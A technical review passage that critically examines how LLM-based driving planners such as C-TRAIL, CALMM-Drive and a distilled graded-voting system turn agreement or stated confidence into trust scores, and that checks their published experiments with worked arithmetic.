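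$$\sum_a y(a)\,Q(a)-\frac{\lambda C_t}{\sqrt{N}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,y)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the shares depart from the prior. It becomes infinite if an action with a positive prior gets no share, so the penalty ensures that every such action gets some. At zero trust, the penalty vanishes and the best solution gives the entire share to the action with the highest estimated value. As trust falls, the search relies more on value estimates but explores less, although Cui and colleagues write that it relies more on exploration too.

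### What a greedy search misses

All estimates and the visit count start at zero, so every score is zero on the first trial. Suppose the software breaks the tie by taking the first action on its list, "idle", and "idle" returns 0.5 every time. With the average prior for five "slower" votes, the rule gives the following results.

| Trust | Trial on which the search first tries "slower" | Does it try the other three actions within fifty trials? |
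|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 2nd | no |
| 0.43 | 4th | no |
| 0.10 | 48th | no |
| 0 | never | no |

The planner takes the most-visited action, so if "slower" also returned 0.5, the planner would choose "slower" at a trust of 0.89 or 0.43. At 0.10 or below, it would choose "idle", which leads only because of its place on the list. In this example, lowering trust only delays the action that the language model recommended and never leads the search to consider a new one.

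A greedy search can also drop a good action after one unlucky result. Frankston and Howard illustrate exploration with two slot machines that pay +1 or −1, one winning 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. The exploration bonus in the ordinary rule keeps the search from ever completely abandoning the worse machine. Without the bonus, the search can abandon the better machine if its first pull loses, because that machine's average is then −1, while the worse machine's average stays above −1 after a single win.

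Chance can distort the result of a trial in C-TRAIL because each trial finishes with random actions. A trial that begins with "slower" may end in a crash because of a random lane change three seconds later. With a large bonus, the search would try "slower" again, and the crash would count for less in the average. When trust is close to zero, the bonus might be too small for the search to try "slower" again.

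How often this happens depends on the size of the rewards, because the planner weighs the bonus against $Q$. The published list of settings gives no reward scale. If each of ten steps could earn a reward of up to 1, returns could approach 9.6. After 49 trials, the bonus for an untried "slower" would be about 4.6 at a trust of 0.89. If the first action averaged 5 or more, the search would never try "slower", even under high trust.

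Negative trust would be worse, because it would turn the bonus into a penalty that is largest for recommended actions the search hasn't tried. C-TRAIL's sigmoid gate should prevent this by keeping trust above zero. A program that passed the raw commonsense trust score to the search could have this problem, because that score can drop to −0.28.

A small change would give the behaviour that Cui and colleagues describe. The software could leave the bonus at full strength and use trust to blend the prior with a uniform one:

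$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(a)=C_t\,\pi(a)+\frac{1-C_t}{5}$$

When trust is zero, every action has a prior of 0.2. Weichart (2025) shows in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* that with a uniform prior, rules in this family reduce to their prior-free form, up to a constant factor. The language model then has no effect on the search, which still explores. In the example above, if all the actions return 0.5, the search tries all five by the 18th trial.

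### The update after each action

After the self-driving vehicle acts, each other vehicle its sensors detect gets a new trust score, and any that is no longer in view keeps its old one. The commonsense part of each score then moves up to 5 per cent of the way towards the neutral value of 0.5, depending on the reward. Even after the worst possible outcome, a score of 0.90 falls only to 0.88. If the trust value for the whole scene also fell by 0.02, the lead that a rival action needs in the search would change by less than 0.004.

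For a hidden vehicle, the reductions accumulate because each update starts from the previous result, but the score still falls slowly. After ten steps at the fastest rate, a score of 0.90 has fallen only to 0.74. Ten steps take ten seconds in the tests and would take 50 to 100 seconds at the planning interval proposed for real vehicles. A label such as "right-ahead" can go out of date in two or three seconds when one car is overtaking another, so the score will usually still be high after the label has become wrong. Good rewards slow the decline further, even though a few seconds of comfortable driving are no evidence of where an unseen car has gone.

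The same rule raises scores below 0.5, and these increases also add up while a vehicle is hidden. If a vehicle with a 2–2–1 split, which scores 0.08, disappears behind a lorry for ten steps of poor rewards, its score rises to 0.25, even though the system has learned nothing new about it and the old label has become less likely to be correct.

Kinematic trust doesn't decay. Cui and colleagues say this is because the software always recomputes it from physical measurements, but their formula recomputes it only for vehicles in view and keeps the last value for the rest.

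### Smoothing the prior over time

C-TRAIL also smooths the Dirichlet parameters from one decision to the next, so that the prior doesn't jump whenever the votes change:

$$\alpha_{t+1}(a)=0.7\,\alpha_t(a)+0.3\,f(a)\,(1+\beta C_{t+1})$$

Each update keeps 70 per cent of the old parameters, so the prior takes time to reflect a change in the model's answers. Suppose all five answers have been "faster" for some time, then vehicle 712 brakes and they all switch to "slower". If trust stays constant, the average prior after one update is 0.53 for "faster" and 0.27 for "slower". After two updates it is 0.39 and 0.41, so "slower" is only slightly ahead. Two updates take two seconds in the tests, but they would take 10 to 20 seconds if the system made a new plan every five to ten seconds. In the sample scene, the gap to vehicle 712 could close in about six seconds.

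Smoothing is also the only step where trust changes the average prior, because parameters set under high trust are larger and contribute more to the sum. If trust was 0.9 for the old answers and is 0.2 for the new ones, "faster" keeps 0.61 after one update and "slower" gets only 0.19. It is reasonable to discount an answer scored as unreliable, but the weight then goes to the previous recommendation, which may be out of date, and the prior becomes no more even.

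Cui and colleagues tested five values for the share of new information. On the highway, the success rate, measured with a 2-metre threshold, was 84.5 per cent with a share of 0.1, 88.3 per cent with the default of 0.3, and 78.2 per cent with 0.9. They attribute the poor result at 0.9 to overreaction to noisy single steps, which is plausible given how much the votes can vary. However, a version with no smoothing over time scored 82.3 per cent, better than the 0.9 version, which has almost no smoothing, and it also did better in the other three simulated scenarios. If too little smoothing were the whole explanation, removing it completely should have been at least as harmful, so the two tests may have differed in some other way.

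The printed pseudocode rebuilds the parameters from the current votes and trust at the start of every search, so the smoothing would have no effect. But the results change with the smoothing rate, which is one sign that the program Cui and colleagues ran differs from the printed algorithm. Their program presumably used the smoothed values.

### Can training lower trust?

The update rules run while the vehicle drives, but C-TRAIL also has a training stage. The trust loss used in training is trust multiplied by the squared error in the planner's forecast. If the forecast is 5 and the result is 3, the squared error is 4, so the loss is 3.6 at a trust of 0.9 and 0.8 at a trust of 0.2. Cui and colleagues argue that this difference pushes the encoder, a small transformer network, to lower its trust output.

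Trust is defined from the votes, the measured motion and fixed weights, not from the encoder's output, so it stays the same when training adjusts the network. It seems to act as a weight on the relations that the network reads. The prior doesn't depend on the network either, since the formula for $\alpha(a)$ contains only votes and trust. A loss can change a quantity only through adjustable parameters that affect it, and the printed definitions of trust and the prior contain none.

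The sigmoid gate is a possible exception. If training sets the gate's threshold or steepness, it could also close the gate. That would lower trust in every scene with the same raw score, whether or not the language model was right.

The forecast error also measures the language model's reliability poorly. The forecast averages trials that finish with random driving, while the actual return comes from a vehicle that plans each step. The forecast and the return would therefore often differ even if every relation and recommendation were correct.

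The trust loss can only lower trust, but Cui and colleagues combine it with a policy loss that can raise it. The policy loss also has trust as a multiplier, and it falls as trust rises whenever the chosen action did better than expected. If trust could be trained, it would settle at a level that reflects both driving results and forecasting errors. Neither loss measures whether a relation label was true.

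### When trust is too low or the answer is late

Cui and colleagues describe a fallback for when the language model takes longer than a set limit or trust falls below a threshold $\eta$. The planner then continues with "exploration-dominant" tree search, without guidance from the model. They do not give values for the time limit or $\eta$.

The fallback needs its own selection rule, because setting trust to zero in the printed rule makes the search greedy. A uniform prior with a full-strength bonus would work, but the search would then change abruptly at the threshold $\eta$. It would explore less and less as trust fell towards $\eta$, then explore freely just below it. If a scene's trust hovers around $\eta$, the planner could alternate between barely testing the alternatives and testing all of them.

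The language-model stage took 13.4 seconds on average in the highway tests, with little variation, but C-TRAIL is meant to replan every five to ten seconds. If the time limit were shorter than the planning interval, almost every answer would arrive too late and the system would normally drive using the fallback. Faster models or stored answers could change that, but the reported experiments did not test either.

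Cui and colleagues say that the fallback ensures "safety continuity". Their closest evidence on this comes from their baseline, a plain tree search. On the highway with more lanes and denser traffic than in training, the baseline succeeded in 22.3 per cent of runs, by the same 2-metre criterion, compared with 86.8 per cent for the full system. The fallback may use better settings than the baseline did, but a planner that loses the language model's guidance in heavy traffic could still perform much worse.

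## Do the driving experiments show that this score tracks correct answers?

The experiments partly show that the score tracks correct answers. When C-TRAIL discards the relations with the lowest trust scores, the remaining ones are right more often, and the improvement is far larger than the variation between runs. But Cui and colleagues do not report how many relations remain, how well agreement works without the kinematic check, or how often a relation with a given score is right. They also test how trust changes when the language model makes mistakes, but the mistakes they insert seem to differ between repeated answers, and an agreement score catches that kind most easily.

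### The test drives

Cui and colleagues tested C-TRAIL in four simulated Highway-env scenarios (highway, merge, roundabout and intersection) and on two German drone-recorded traffic datasets, highD (motorways) and rounD (roundabouts). Each run lasted ten one-second steps. They collected 100,000 steps per simulated scenario, repeated every experiment with five random seeds, and used both GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. The results below are for GPT-4o unless stated otherwise.

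Their main measure is a success rate with a threshold of 2 metres. They describe it as reflecting safety, but they don't say which distance has to stay under or over 2 metres. Their other driving measures are distances from a reference path, so success most likely means that the vehicle ends within 2 metres of the reference endpoint. If so, the success rate measures imitation more than safety. A vehicle that finishes safely in the next lane, 4 metres away, would fail. A vehicle would also fail if it made the same 5 metres per second increase in speed as the reference but did so one second later, because it would finish about 5 metres behind.

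A separate measure, relation prediction accuracy, is the share of the language model's predicted relations that match the true relations taken from the vehicles' kinematic data. It is the only published measure of whether the model's answers are correct.

On the highway, C-TRAIL succeeds in 88.3% of runs, compared with 73.2% for DiLu, the strongest of the seven baselines. Across the four simulated scenarios, the gap averages 17.0 points and is widest at the intersection, where C-TRAIL succeeds in 84.2% of runs and DiLu in 64.0%. On the highD and rounD recordings, C-TRAIL's success rates are 85.7% and 83.0%, between 15.2 and 17.9 points ahead of DiLu. In tests with more traffic, some of which also add a lane, C-TRAIL's success rate falls by 1.7 points on average and DiLu's by 8.4.

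These large differences are between whole systems. C-TRAIL has a tree search, five answers per decision and a training stage as well as a trust score, so its lead over DiLu can't show which of these helped. The choice of language model made little difference. GPT-3.5-turbo came within 2.3 points of GPT-4o in all six settings and was slightly ahead at the roundabout.

### Filtering out low-trust relations

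In the most informative experiment, the planner receives the model's relations unfiltered, filtered by kinematic trust alone, or filtered by both scores. Each cell below gives relation accuracy, then success rate (2-metre threshold).

| Scenario | No filter | Kinematic trust only | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 68.4% / 74.8% | 79.6% / 82.7% | 89.3% / 88.3% |
| Merge | 65.1% / 71.5% | 76.3% / 80.3% | 86.8% / 87.1% |
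| Intersection | 58.7% / 66.2% | 71.5% / 76.1% | 82.4% / 84.2% |
| Average, including roundabout | 63.4% / 70.7% | 75.6% / 79.5% | 86.1% / 86.2% |

Both measures improve at every step in every scenario. The 95% confidence intervals extend at most about 3 points either side, so chance does not plausibly explain the improvement. If the two scores were unrelated to correctness, discarding relations by score would not change accuracy, so together the scores carry some information about which relations are correct.

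How much information depends on coverage, which Cui and colleagues do not give. Simple arithmetic sets an upper limit. If filtering only removes relations and never corrects them, the correct ones that remain can't outnumber the correct ones at the start. Out of 100 relations, 63.4 are right before filtering. If the filter keeps $n$ of them and 86.1% of those are right, then

$$0.861\,n\le 63.4,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\le 73.6$$

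The full filter therefore discards at least 26% of the relations, and at least 29% at the intersection, where the model does worst. The share it keeps could be arbitrarily small. The next table shows three filters that would each produce the published accuracy of 86.1%. Its last column gives each filter's AUROC, treating the filter as a score with two values, keep and discard.

| Correct relations kept | Wrong relations kept | Coverage | AUROC of the keep-or-discard decision |
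|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 28% | 74% | 0.86 |
| 50% | 14% | 37% | 0.68 |
| 10% | 3% | 7% | 0.54 |

The first filter would be very useful. The last would discard nine out of ten correct relations and would separate correct relations from incorrect ones only slightly better than chance. The rise in success makes the last row unlikely, since a planner without almost all its relations would presumably not drive better, but it doesn't show which of the first two rows is right.

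The missing figures would have taken little extra work to calculate. In most research on language models, somebody has to label each answer as right or wrong by hand. Here the simulator provides every position, and Cui and colleagues had already marked each relation right or wrong to measure accuracy. They could have used those marks and the trust scores to plot accuracy against coverage at every threshold, and to calculate AUROC and calibration error.

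### How much of the gain comes from agreement?

The kinematic check, which needs no repeated answers, accounts for 12.2 of the 22.7 points gained in relation accuracy and 8.8 of the 15.5 gained in success. Adding commonsense trust, the part based on agreement, brings the other 10.5 and 6.7 points. No experiment tests a filter that uses agreement alone. If both scores mostly catch the same bad answers, agreement alone might achieve nearly the full improvement, and the kinematic check would be redundant. Agreement alone might achieve much less if it works well only on answers that have passed the kinematic check.

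It is also puzzling that the kinematic check improves relation accuracy, because it doesn't use relation labels such as "right-ahead". It only compares the vehicle's predicted motion under the recommended action with the motion that the sensors then observe. Perhaps answers that recommend an odd action also tend to misplace vehicles. Or the fourth term in the score, which Cui and colleagues call lane consistency and define only as 0 or 1, might compare the model's label with the lane in which the sensors placed the vehicle. The filter would then have access to part of the correct answer, and the improvement would be little evidence that agreement or physical feasibility tracks correctness.

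Voting could also explain some of the gain. Cui and colleagues combine the five answers into one set of relations, but they don't say whether the unfiltered 63.4% refers to single answers or to the combined ones. Suppose it refers to single answers. If each were right 63.4% of the time, independently of the others, the majority label would be right at least 74% of the time, even without discarding any answers. Answers to the same prompt aren't independent, so the effect of voting would be smaller. A fair comparison would use the majority label in all three columns.

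### Mistakes that software could prevent

It is strange to need a trust score for the relations in this test, because ordinary software can calculate them. *Talk2DM* (2026) describes a system that answers plain-language questions about live traffic maps. The system calculates the direction angle between two vehicles and uses a formula to assign front, rear, left or right. It assigns "same lane", "left lane" or "right lane" in the same way. This kind of calculation gives the same answer every time and covers every vehicle the sensors detect. C-TRAIL's test already needs a similar calculation to mark the model's answers, yet the planner relies on a language model that is wrong more than a third of the time.

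The sample prompt already contains the answers in words. It describes vehicle 992 as "ahead and right of the ego vehicle" and vehicle 712 as in the same lane and ahead. The model only has to turn these descriptions into the labels RightAhead and Ahead. If all the prompts look like this one, an error rate of 36.6% is surprisingly high for GPT-4o and raises the question of what the errors were.

All five examples of bad output that Cui and colleagues give are errors of form, although they write that the examples reveal inconsistent relations and infeasible actions. One names a relation "TopLeft", and another puts two vehicle numbers in the wrong order. In a third, both direction labels are correct, but the output lacks the ego vehicle's number and the field names "Action" and "Relation". If the accuracy measure counts such output as wrong, then some of the 36.6% are answers that a few lines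 of code could reject or repair. Filtering by agreement would raise accuracy by removing them, but this would not show that agreement detects a misunderstanding of the traffic. Separate counts of malformed answers and misplaced vehicles would settle this, but Cui and colleagues do not provide them.

### High trust, many wrong relations

In the published highway results, average trust settles at 0.89 in normal driving, but only 68.4% of the unfiltered relations are correct. If both figures describe the same relations, reading the score as a probability would overestimate accuracy by about 21 points. Expected calibration error would then be at least about 0.21, because it can't be smaller than the difference between the average score and overall accuracy.

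The two figures also limit how much the model's answers could have varied when it was wrong. The combined score is commonsense trust multiplied by a gate value between 0 and 1, which depends on kinematic trust. A combined score of 0.89 therefore requires an average commonsense trust of at least 0.89, or no more than 0.11 below the maximum. Suppose that all the disagreement fell on vehicles whose most common label was wrong, 31.6% of the total, which is the best case for the score. Their average commonsense trust would be

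$$1-\frac{0.11}{0.316}\approx 0.65$$

A vehicle gets this score when four of the five answers agree. So even in the best case, the typical wrong relation would have had about four of the five votes, and the model would have repeated most of its errors across answers. A high enough threshold could still remove those errors in this best case, because every correct relation would be unanimous. But if some of the disagreement fell on correct relations, the wrong ones would have scored even higher.

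The average trust score of 0.89 may instead cover only the relations that survived the filter. Of those, 89.3% are right, so the two averages would nearly match, but that wouldn't establish that the score is calibrated. If half the relations scored 1.00 and half scored 0.78, and 89.3% of each half were right, the averages would match just as well, but the score would be useless for ranking the relations.

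### Removing parts of the system

Cui and colleagues also switched off parts of C-TRAIL to see how much each contributes. The success rates below again use the 2-metre threshold.

| Version | Highway | Merge | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.3% | 87.1% | 85.2% | 84.2% |
| Without trust weighting | 72.4% | 70.1% | 68.5% | 65.7% |
| Without the Dirichlet prior | 63.5% | 60.2% | 58.7% | 55.3% |

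Without trust weighting, the system does about as well as DiLu, which supports the view that handling unreliable answers matters a great deal in this design. Which part of the handling matters is less clear. To remove the weighting, Cui and colleagues set the trust in every relation to 1 at the input of the neural network that encodes the scene. Trust on the highway is normally 0.89, so the average change is small. Even if the change also reached the tree search, it would strengthen the exploration bonus there by only 12%, which seems too small to explain a 15.9-point drop in success.

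The more likely cause is that setting every relation's trust to 1 also disables the filter. Success rates without the filter are within 2.4 points of those without trust weighting. Both experiments may therefore measure the benefit of discarding bad relations, and neither gives much evidence that a relation scored 0.9 deserves more influence than one scored 0.7. A further experiment could keep the filter and either give every remaining relation the same trust or shuffle the scores among them. If success didn't fall, the differences between those scores would not matter to the driving.

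Removing the Dirichlet prior causes the bigger loss, up to 28.9 points at the intersection. This change removes the model's action votes from the search along with the trust that scales them, so it shows that the model's recommendations help the search but doesn't test the trust score. The recommendations may help just as much at a constant level of trust.

The ablation table doesn't support Cui and colleagues' conclusion that trust is especially important in unfamiliar conditions, where they say removing it lowers the result by up to 18.5 points. The published drop of that size is at the intersection, from 84.2% to 65.7%, and 84.2% is the full system's result in the familiar configuration. With denser traffic, the full system scores 82.1%.

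### Failures and sudden cut-ins

Cui and colleagues attribute an average of 47.7% of the failures in four of the settings (highway, roundabout and the two sets of recordings) to policy errors, in which the prior gives conflicting actions similar weight. Another 33.3% are model errors, in which the planner's representation of the scene is incomplete, and 19.0% are mapping errors, in which the simulator carries out a different action from the one the language model specified. Model errors make up a larger share of failures at roundabouts (35.8% in simulation and 38.5% in the recordings) than on the highway (28.6%).

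In one of the model errors, the filter removed an approaching car. Relation accuracy doesn't measure this kind of harm, because deleting a wrong relation raises accuracy whether or not the planner needed to know about the car. Deleting a correct relation lowers accuracy slightly, but a filter that deletes many correct relations still scores higher if it deletes even more wrong ones.

Cui and colleagues propose handling model errors with a conservative trust threshold and a rule-based fallback. If "conservative" means a higher threshold, the filter would remove more vehicles and this failure would become more common, unless the fallback puts the vehicles back. The breakdown also doesn't separate failures caused by a missing vehicle from those caused by a wrong relation that passed the filter, and it doesn't give the trust score just before each failure. Comparing those scores with the scores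 in successful runs would show whether low trust predicts a crash.

In another test, 30% of the surrounding vehicles cut in suddenly at less than 15 metres. C-TRAIL's success rate fell by 8.7 points on the highway and 10.4 at the roundabout, while DiLu's fell by 14.8 and 15.5. GRAD, a planner without a language model, fell by 8.7 and 9.9 points, although it started from much lower success rates of about 30%. Cui and colleagues nonetheless call C-TRAIL's drop the smallest of the three methods they compared.

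The C-TRAIL paper credits part of the system's resilience to "closing rapidly" relations, which signal a possible cut-in. The permitted list has eight relations, all directions, and "closing rapidly" isn't among them. The paper also says trust fell when the cut-ins happened, but reports no trust scores for these runs.

### Injecting errors

In the most direct test of whether trust responds to wrong answers, Cui and colleagues replaced 40% of the model's relations with random incorrect ones from the fourth step of highway runs onward. Trust fell from 0.87 at the fourth step to 0.43 by the tenth, but stayed near 0.89 in undisturbed runs. They conclude that the system detects the conflict between the model's relations and the observed motion, and corrects itself.

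Whether the result supports that conclusion depends on how they inserted the errors, because C-TRAIL asks for each relation five times. Suppose that all five answers are correct and unanimous before the injection, that each of the seven wrong labels is equally likely, and that the entropy uses natural logarithms. The formula for commonsense trust then gives these expected scores:

| Which relations the software replaces | Expected commonsense trust |
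|---|---|
| 40% of the labels, chosen separately in each of the five answers | 0.36 |
| All five labels for 40% of the vehicles, with a new random label each time | 0.61 |
| All five labels for 40% of the vehicles, with the same wrong label each time | 1.00 |

The reported 0.43 lies between the values in the first two rows, where the five answers contradict one another. In the last row, two of every five vehicles are in the wrong place, but commonsense trust stays at its maximum.

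No other part of the printed method explains the fall. Cui and colleagues attribute it to the update after each action, which pulls scores towards 0.5, but at its fastest that update would take a score from 0.87 to only about 0.77 in six steps:

$$0.5+0.37\times 0.95^6\approx 0.77$$

The injected errors changed relations, but the kinematic trust formula uses only the recommended action and measured motion. Kinematic trust could still lower the combined score if the vehicle began to move unexpectedly. The natural explanation is that the errors were scattered, changing from one answer to the next, and that trust fell because the votes no longer agreed. If so, the experiment confirms that the formula responds to disagreement, which is already clear from the formula. It does not show what happens when the model makes the same mistake five times.

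The score seems to react less to the model's own errors than to inserted ones. About 32% of highway relations are wrong before any errors are inserted, yet trust is 0.89, only 0.11 below the maximum. If the software replaced right and wrong relations alike, the injection raised the share of wrong relations by about 27 points, to 59%. Trust fell by about another 0.46, roughly four times the first drop. This comparison again assumes that the 0.89 covers all relations and not just the filtered ones. The injection experiment may therefore overstate how well the score detects the model's own errors.

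A more demanding error injection would be easy to run. The software could swap left and right in all five answers, as a model with the wrong sign convention would, and record both trust and driving results. Cui and colleagues publish a trust curve for one scenario and one error rate. They publish no success rate for the disturbed runs, so their results don't show whether the fall in trust made the driving safer.

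### Newer models and independent tests

C-TRAIL appears to have no published replication or critique as of October 2026, and no test of its trust score with a current language model. GPT-3.5-turbo dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024. A newer model might well make fewer mistakes on a task as simple as naming a direction, but that wouldn't necessarily make the score more useful. If the scattered mistakes disappeared first, the remaining mistakes would be the repeated ones, and checking for agreement would detect a smaller share of them.

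Experiments with other models in the same simulator suggest that it may be too easy to reveal much about the score. *Steins;Gate Drive* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 mini with a different planning method, reports many test conditions without a collision and does not claim on that basis to be safer than other language-model drivers. Most of its conditions have only ten runs. Ten runs without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate of up to 26%, and they include no crashes to compare with a trust score.

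A model can also succeed often in this simulator without describing the traffic accurately. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025), two fairly small open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, drove without a separate planner or a trust score. Gemma3-12B succeeded in 91% of runs on the standard highway and 94% on a faster version of the scenario, where success mainly means avoiding collisions. It drove very slowly and never changed lanes. A model that nearly always answers "slower" or "idle" would get almost perfect agreement on its actions and a high success rate, even if it could not locate the other cars.

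## How do other driving systems attach confidence to a model's judgement?

C-TRAIL infers confidence from agreement among repeated answers. Other research systems ask the language model how sure it is, use the probability it assigns to its own output, or adjust the confidence as new camera frames arrive. Most of these scores only rank options against each other, so they don't show when every option is doubtful. The published tests mainly show that vehicles drive better with the score than without it. There is much less evidence on whether judgements with high scores are more often right, and none of these systems comes with a calibration test.

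### Asking the model how sure it is

CALMM-Drive, which Yao and colleagues published in December 2024, sends GPT-4o a prompt every two seconds. The prompt contains a bird's-eye image of the surrounding 100 by 100 metres and a written description of nearby road users. GPT-4o describes the scene, names three possible decisions, and states a confidence between 0 and 1 for each. Confidence that a model states when asked is called verbalised confidence. The temperature is zero, so agreement among repeated answers would be very weak evidence that they are reliable.

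The prompt asks the model how confident it is that each choice will meet a goal combining safety, efficiency and comfort. In one of the two published examples, pedestrians are ahead and the right lane is clear. GPT-4o gives 0.9 to accelerating into the right lane, 0.7 to changing lane at constant speed and 0.35 to slowing down in the present lane. It describes slowing down as possibly safe but inefficient, so the low score doesn't mean the action is probably dangerous. The scores also aren't shares of one probability, because they add up to 1.95. In the other example, at a junction, the scores are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. GPT-4o may be using much the same descending scale each time, but two examples are too few to tell.

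For each decision, a path generator proposes 128 candidate paths and refines them, and the planner keeps the best one. It then compares the three remaining paths by

$$S_k=c_k\,F_k^{0.3}\,G_k$$

where $c_k$ is the stated confidence, $F_k$ measures how closely the path follows the decision, and $G_k$ is a general quality score from hand-written rules on safety, comfort and similar matters. $F_k$ and $G_k$ both lie between 0 and 1. With the confidences above and equal $F_k$, the constant-speed lane change wins only if its quality score is more than 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, times that of the accelerating one. Slowing down would need a quality score about 2.6 times as high.

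Only the ratios between the confidences affect the choice of path. The planner would have picked the same path if GPT-4o had given 0.09, 0.07 and 0.035 instead. Overstating every confidence by the same factor therefore has no effect, but very low confidence in all three suggestions doesn't reduce the model's influence either. A path with a quality score of zero still loses to any path with a positive score, however confident the model is, so the rules can block a bad decision.

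A bias towards one type of action does not cancel out. When Yao and colleagues also ran CALMM-Drive with other models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B usually understood the scene well but tended to give higher confidence to overly cautious actions, and it did no better than an older model from the same series.

### Does the stated confidence help?

The tests use nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic. A run counts as successful unless it scores zero, which happens if the vehicle collides, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or makes too little progress. In non-reactive runs, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, while in reactive runs a simple driving model controls them. Yao and colleagues removed terms from the scoring rule and repeated the tests on a set of ordinary scenarios called Test14-Random. The counts in brackets assume a set of 261 scenarios, which fits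 the published percentages.

| What decides between the three paths | Success, non-reactive | Success, reactive |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, decision-following and quality | 95.02% (248) | 95.79% (250) |
| Decision-following and quality | 93.87% (245) | 93.10% (243) |
| Quality alone | 93.87% (245) | 93.49% (244) |
| Confidence alone | 93.10% (243) | 93.49% (244) |

This comparison is a cleaner test of a confidence score than any in the C-TRAIL paper, because GPT-4o proposes the decisions in every row and only the way they are weighed changes. The confidence term adds three successes in one mode and seven in the other, which is encouraging but small. The path generator uses random numbers, and each version has only one published result per mode, with no range for repeated runs. Other settings matter about as much. For example, asking for five decisions instead of three added four successes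 in reactive mode.

The weight on confidence also matters. When Yao and colleagues reduced the exponent on confidence from 1 to 0.1, reactive success fell to 92.72%, about the same as without the term. Raising the exponent to 10 lowered the overall reactive driving score from 87.11 to 83.11, close to the 82.84 the planner gets from confidence alone. Asking for the confidences in the same step as the decisions, instead of afterwards, led to three fewer reactive successes.

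None of this shows that GPT-4o judges its own reliability. It might list good decisions first and attach lower numbers as it goes down the list. A control version could give the three decisions fixed confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.35 in the order that GPT-4o ranks them. If that version drove equally well, GPT-4o's own numbers would add nothing beyond its ranking.

### Ten votes, each with a grade

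*Decision-Making with Lightweight Confidence-Aware Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (Yao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, combines stated confidence with repeated sampling. The method sends the same scene description to DeepSeek-V3 ten times, at a temperature of 0.7. Each answer reasons through the scene and ends with one action. A separate query for each answer then asks the model how likely that answer's reasoning is to be correct, from 0 to 1. The query leaves out the other nine answers, because a model that is shown the majority view may go along with it.

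If answer $i$ recommends action $a_i$ and gets grade $c_i$, the probability of action $a$ is its share of all the grades:

$$p(a)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,a_i=a}c_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

Suppose six answers recommend keeping the lane at the present speed, each with a grade of 0.6, and four recommend slowing down, each with a grade of 0.9. Both sets of grades add up to 3.6, so the 6–4 majority becomes a tie. C-TRAIL's score would be based only on the 6–4 split, not on the grades.

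To overturn a 6–4 majority, the minority's average grade must be more than 1.5 times the majority's. The ratio must exceed about 2.3 for a 7–3 majority and 4 for an 8–2 majority. If a model grades nearly all its answers between 0.7 and 0.95, the grades can't overturn any of these majorities.

Dividing by the total also removes any doubt that applies to all the answers. If all ten answers recommend accelerating and the grader gives each only 0.2, accelerating still gets a probability of 1, even though the grader rated the reasoning in every answer as probably wrong. Keeping the average grade as a second number would preserve that doubt without any extra grading.

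Yao and colleagues run this voting in advance, not on the road. They use the results from about 10,200 training examples to train Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters. This is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the answers of a large "teacher" model. The student's prompt includes up to three similar past scenes with the teacher's explanations. The student predicts all the action probabilities from this prompt in a single step, before it writes any explanation. Its output therefore predicts how the votes and grades would have come out.

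### A small lead can decide the path

The planner drops any action to which the student gives a probability below 0.1. It generates a path for each remaining action, as in CALMM-Drive, and chooses the one with the highest value of

$$p(a)\,F_a^{0.1}\,G_a^{0.3}$$

The exponent of 0.3 on quality gives the probabilities far more power than the stated confidences had in CALMM-Drive, where the exponent was 1. If two paths follow their decisions equally well, the one with a probability of 0.4 beats the one with 0.6 only if its quality score is more than

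$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/0.3}\approx 3.9$$

times as high. Against a split of 0.8 to 0.2, the required ratio is about 100. Quality scores can't exceed 1, so the leading path loses only if its own score is below about 0.01. In practice, a clear majority decides the manoeuvre unless its path is nearly worthless by the planner's own rules.

This means that errors in the probabilities can lead to a worse choice of path. In the 6–4 example, the grades produce a tie, and the better path wins. If every answer had received the same grade, the majority action would win even if the other path were three times as good. The rule would be harmless with well-calibrated probabilities, but vote shares are not necessarily calibrated.

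### What the grades add

The group built the system in steps and tested each version on Test14-Random and Test14-Hard, a set of rarer, harder scenarios. The published percentages for Test14-Hard are consistent with a total of 272 scenarios, since 233 successes give 85.66%, 236 give 86.76%, 237 give 87.13% and 243 give 89.34%. Each scenario therefore changes the success rate by 0.37 percentage points. The table shows the number of successful runs, by the same nuPlan criterion as before.

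| Version | Hard, non-reactive | Hard, reactive | Random, non-reactive | Random, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per scene | 233 | 233 | 245 | 247 |
| Ten votes | 237 | 236 | 250 | 249 |
| Votes with confidence grades | 236 | 240 | 252 | 249 |
| Student also learns the full probabilities | 238 | 241 | 249 | 251 |
| Full system, with combined explanations | 243 | 244 | 253 | 251 |

Grading lost one scenario in the non-reactive runs on Test14-Hard, which is no evidence of harm. Across all four columns, voting added 14 successes in 1,066 runs, grading added 5, and training on full probabilities added 2. The last step added 12. In that step, the student learns from text written by another model, DeepSeek-R1, which gives one explanation covering all the recommended actions. Better training text therefore helped about as much as voting and more than grading. Together, the four changes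 raised successes from 958 to 991, or about three percentage points.

Even the 5 successes from grading are hard to attribute to the probabilities. In the second and third rows, the student learns only the winning action, so a grade affects its target only if it changes the winner. In the third row, the student also trains on the highest-graded answer for the winning action instead of an arbitrary one, so the gain may come from better explanations. A version of the full system with ungraded votes would isolate what the grades contribute, but the published table doesn't include one.

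Examples in the group's follow-up, *LUNA-AD* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), hint that the grades seldom change the final probabilities much. The probabilities again come from ten votes. Two scenes have a split of 0.802 to 0.198, and in two others the leading actions have 0.903 and 0.901. Ungraded votes of 8–2 and 9–1 would give almost exactly these numbers. If those were the votes, the average grades for the majority and the minority differed by at most about 3 per cent, so the grader (GPT-4o in these examples) was nearly as confident in the losing answers as in the winning ones.

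### Matching the teacher and matching a driver

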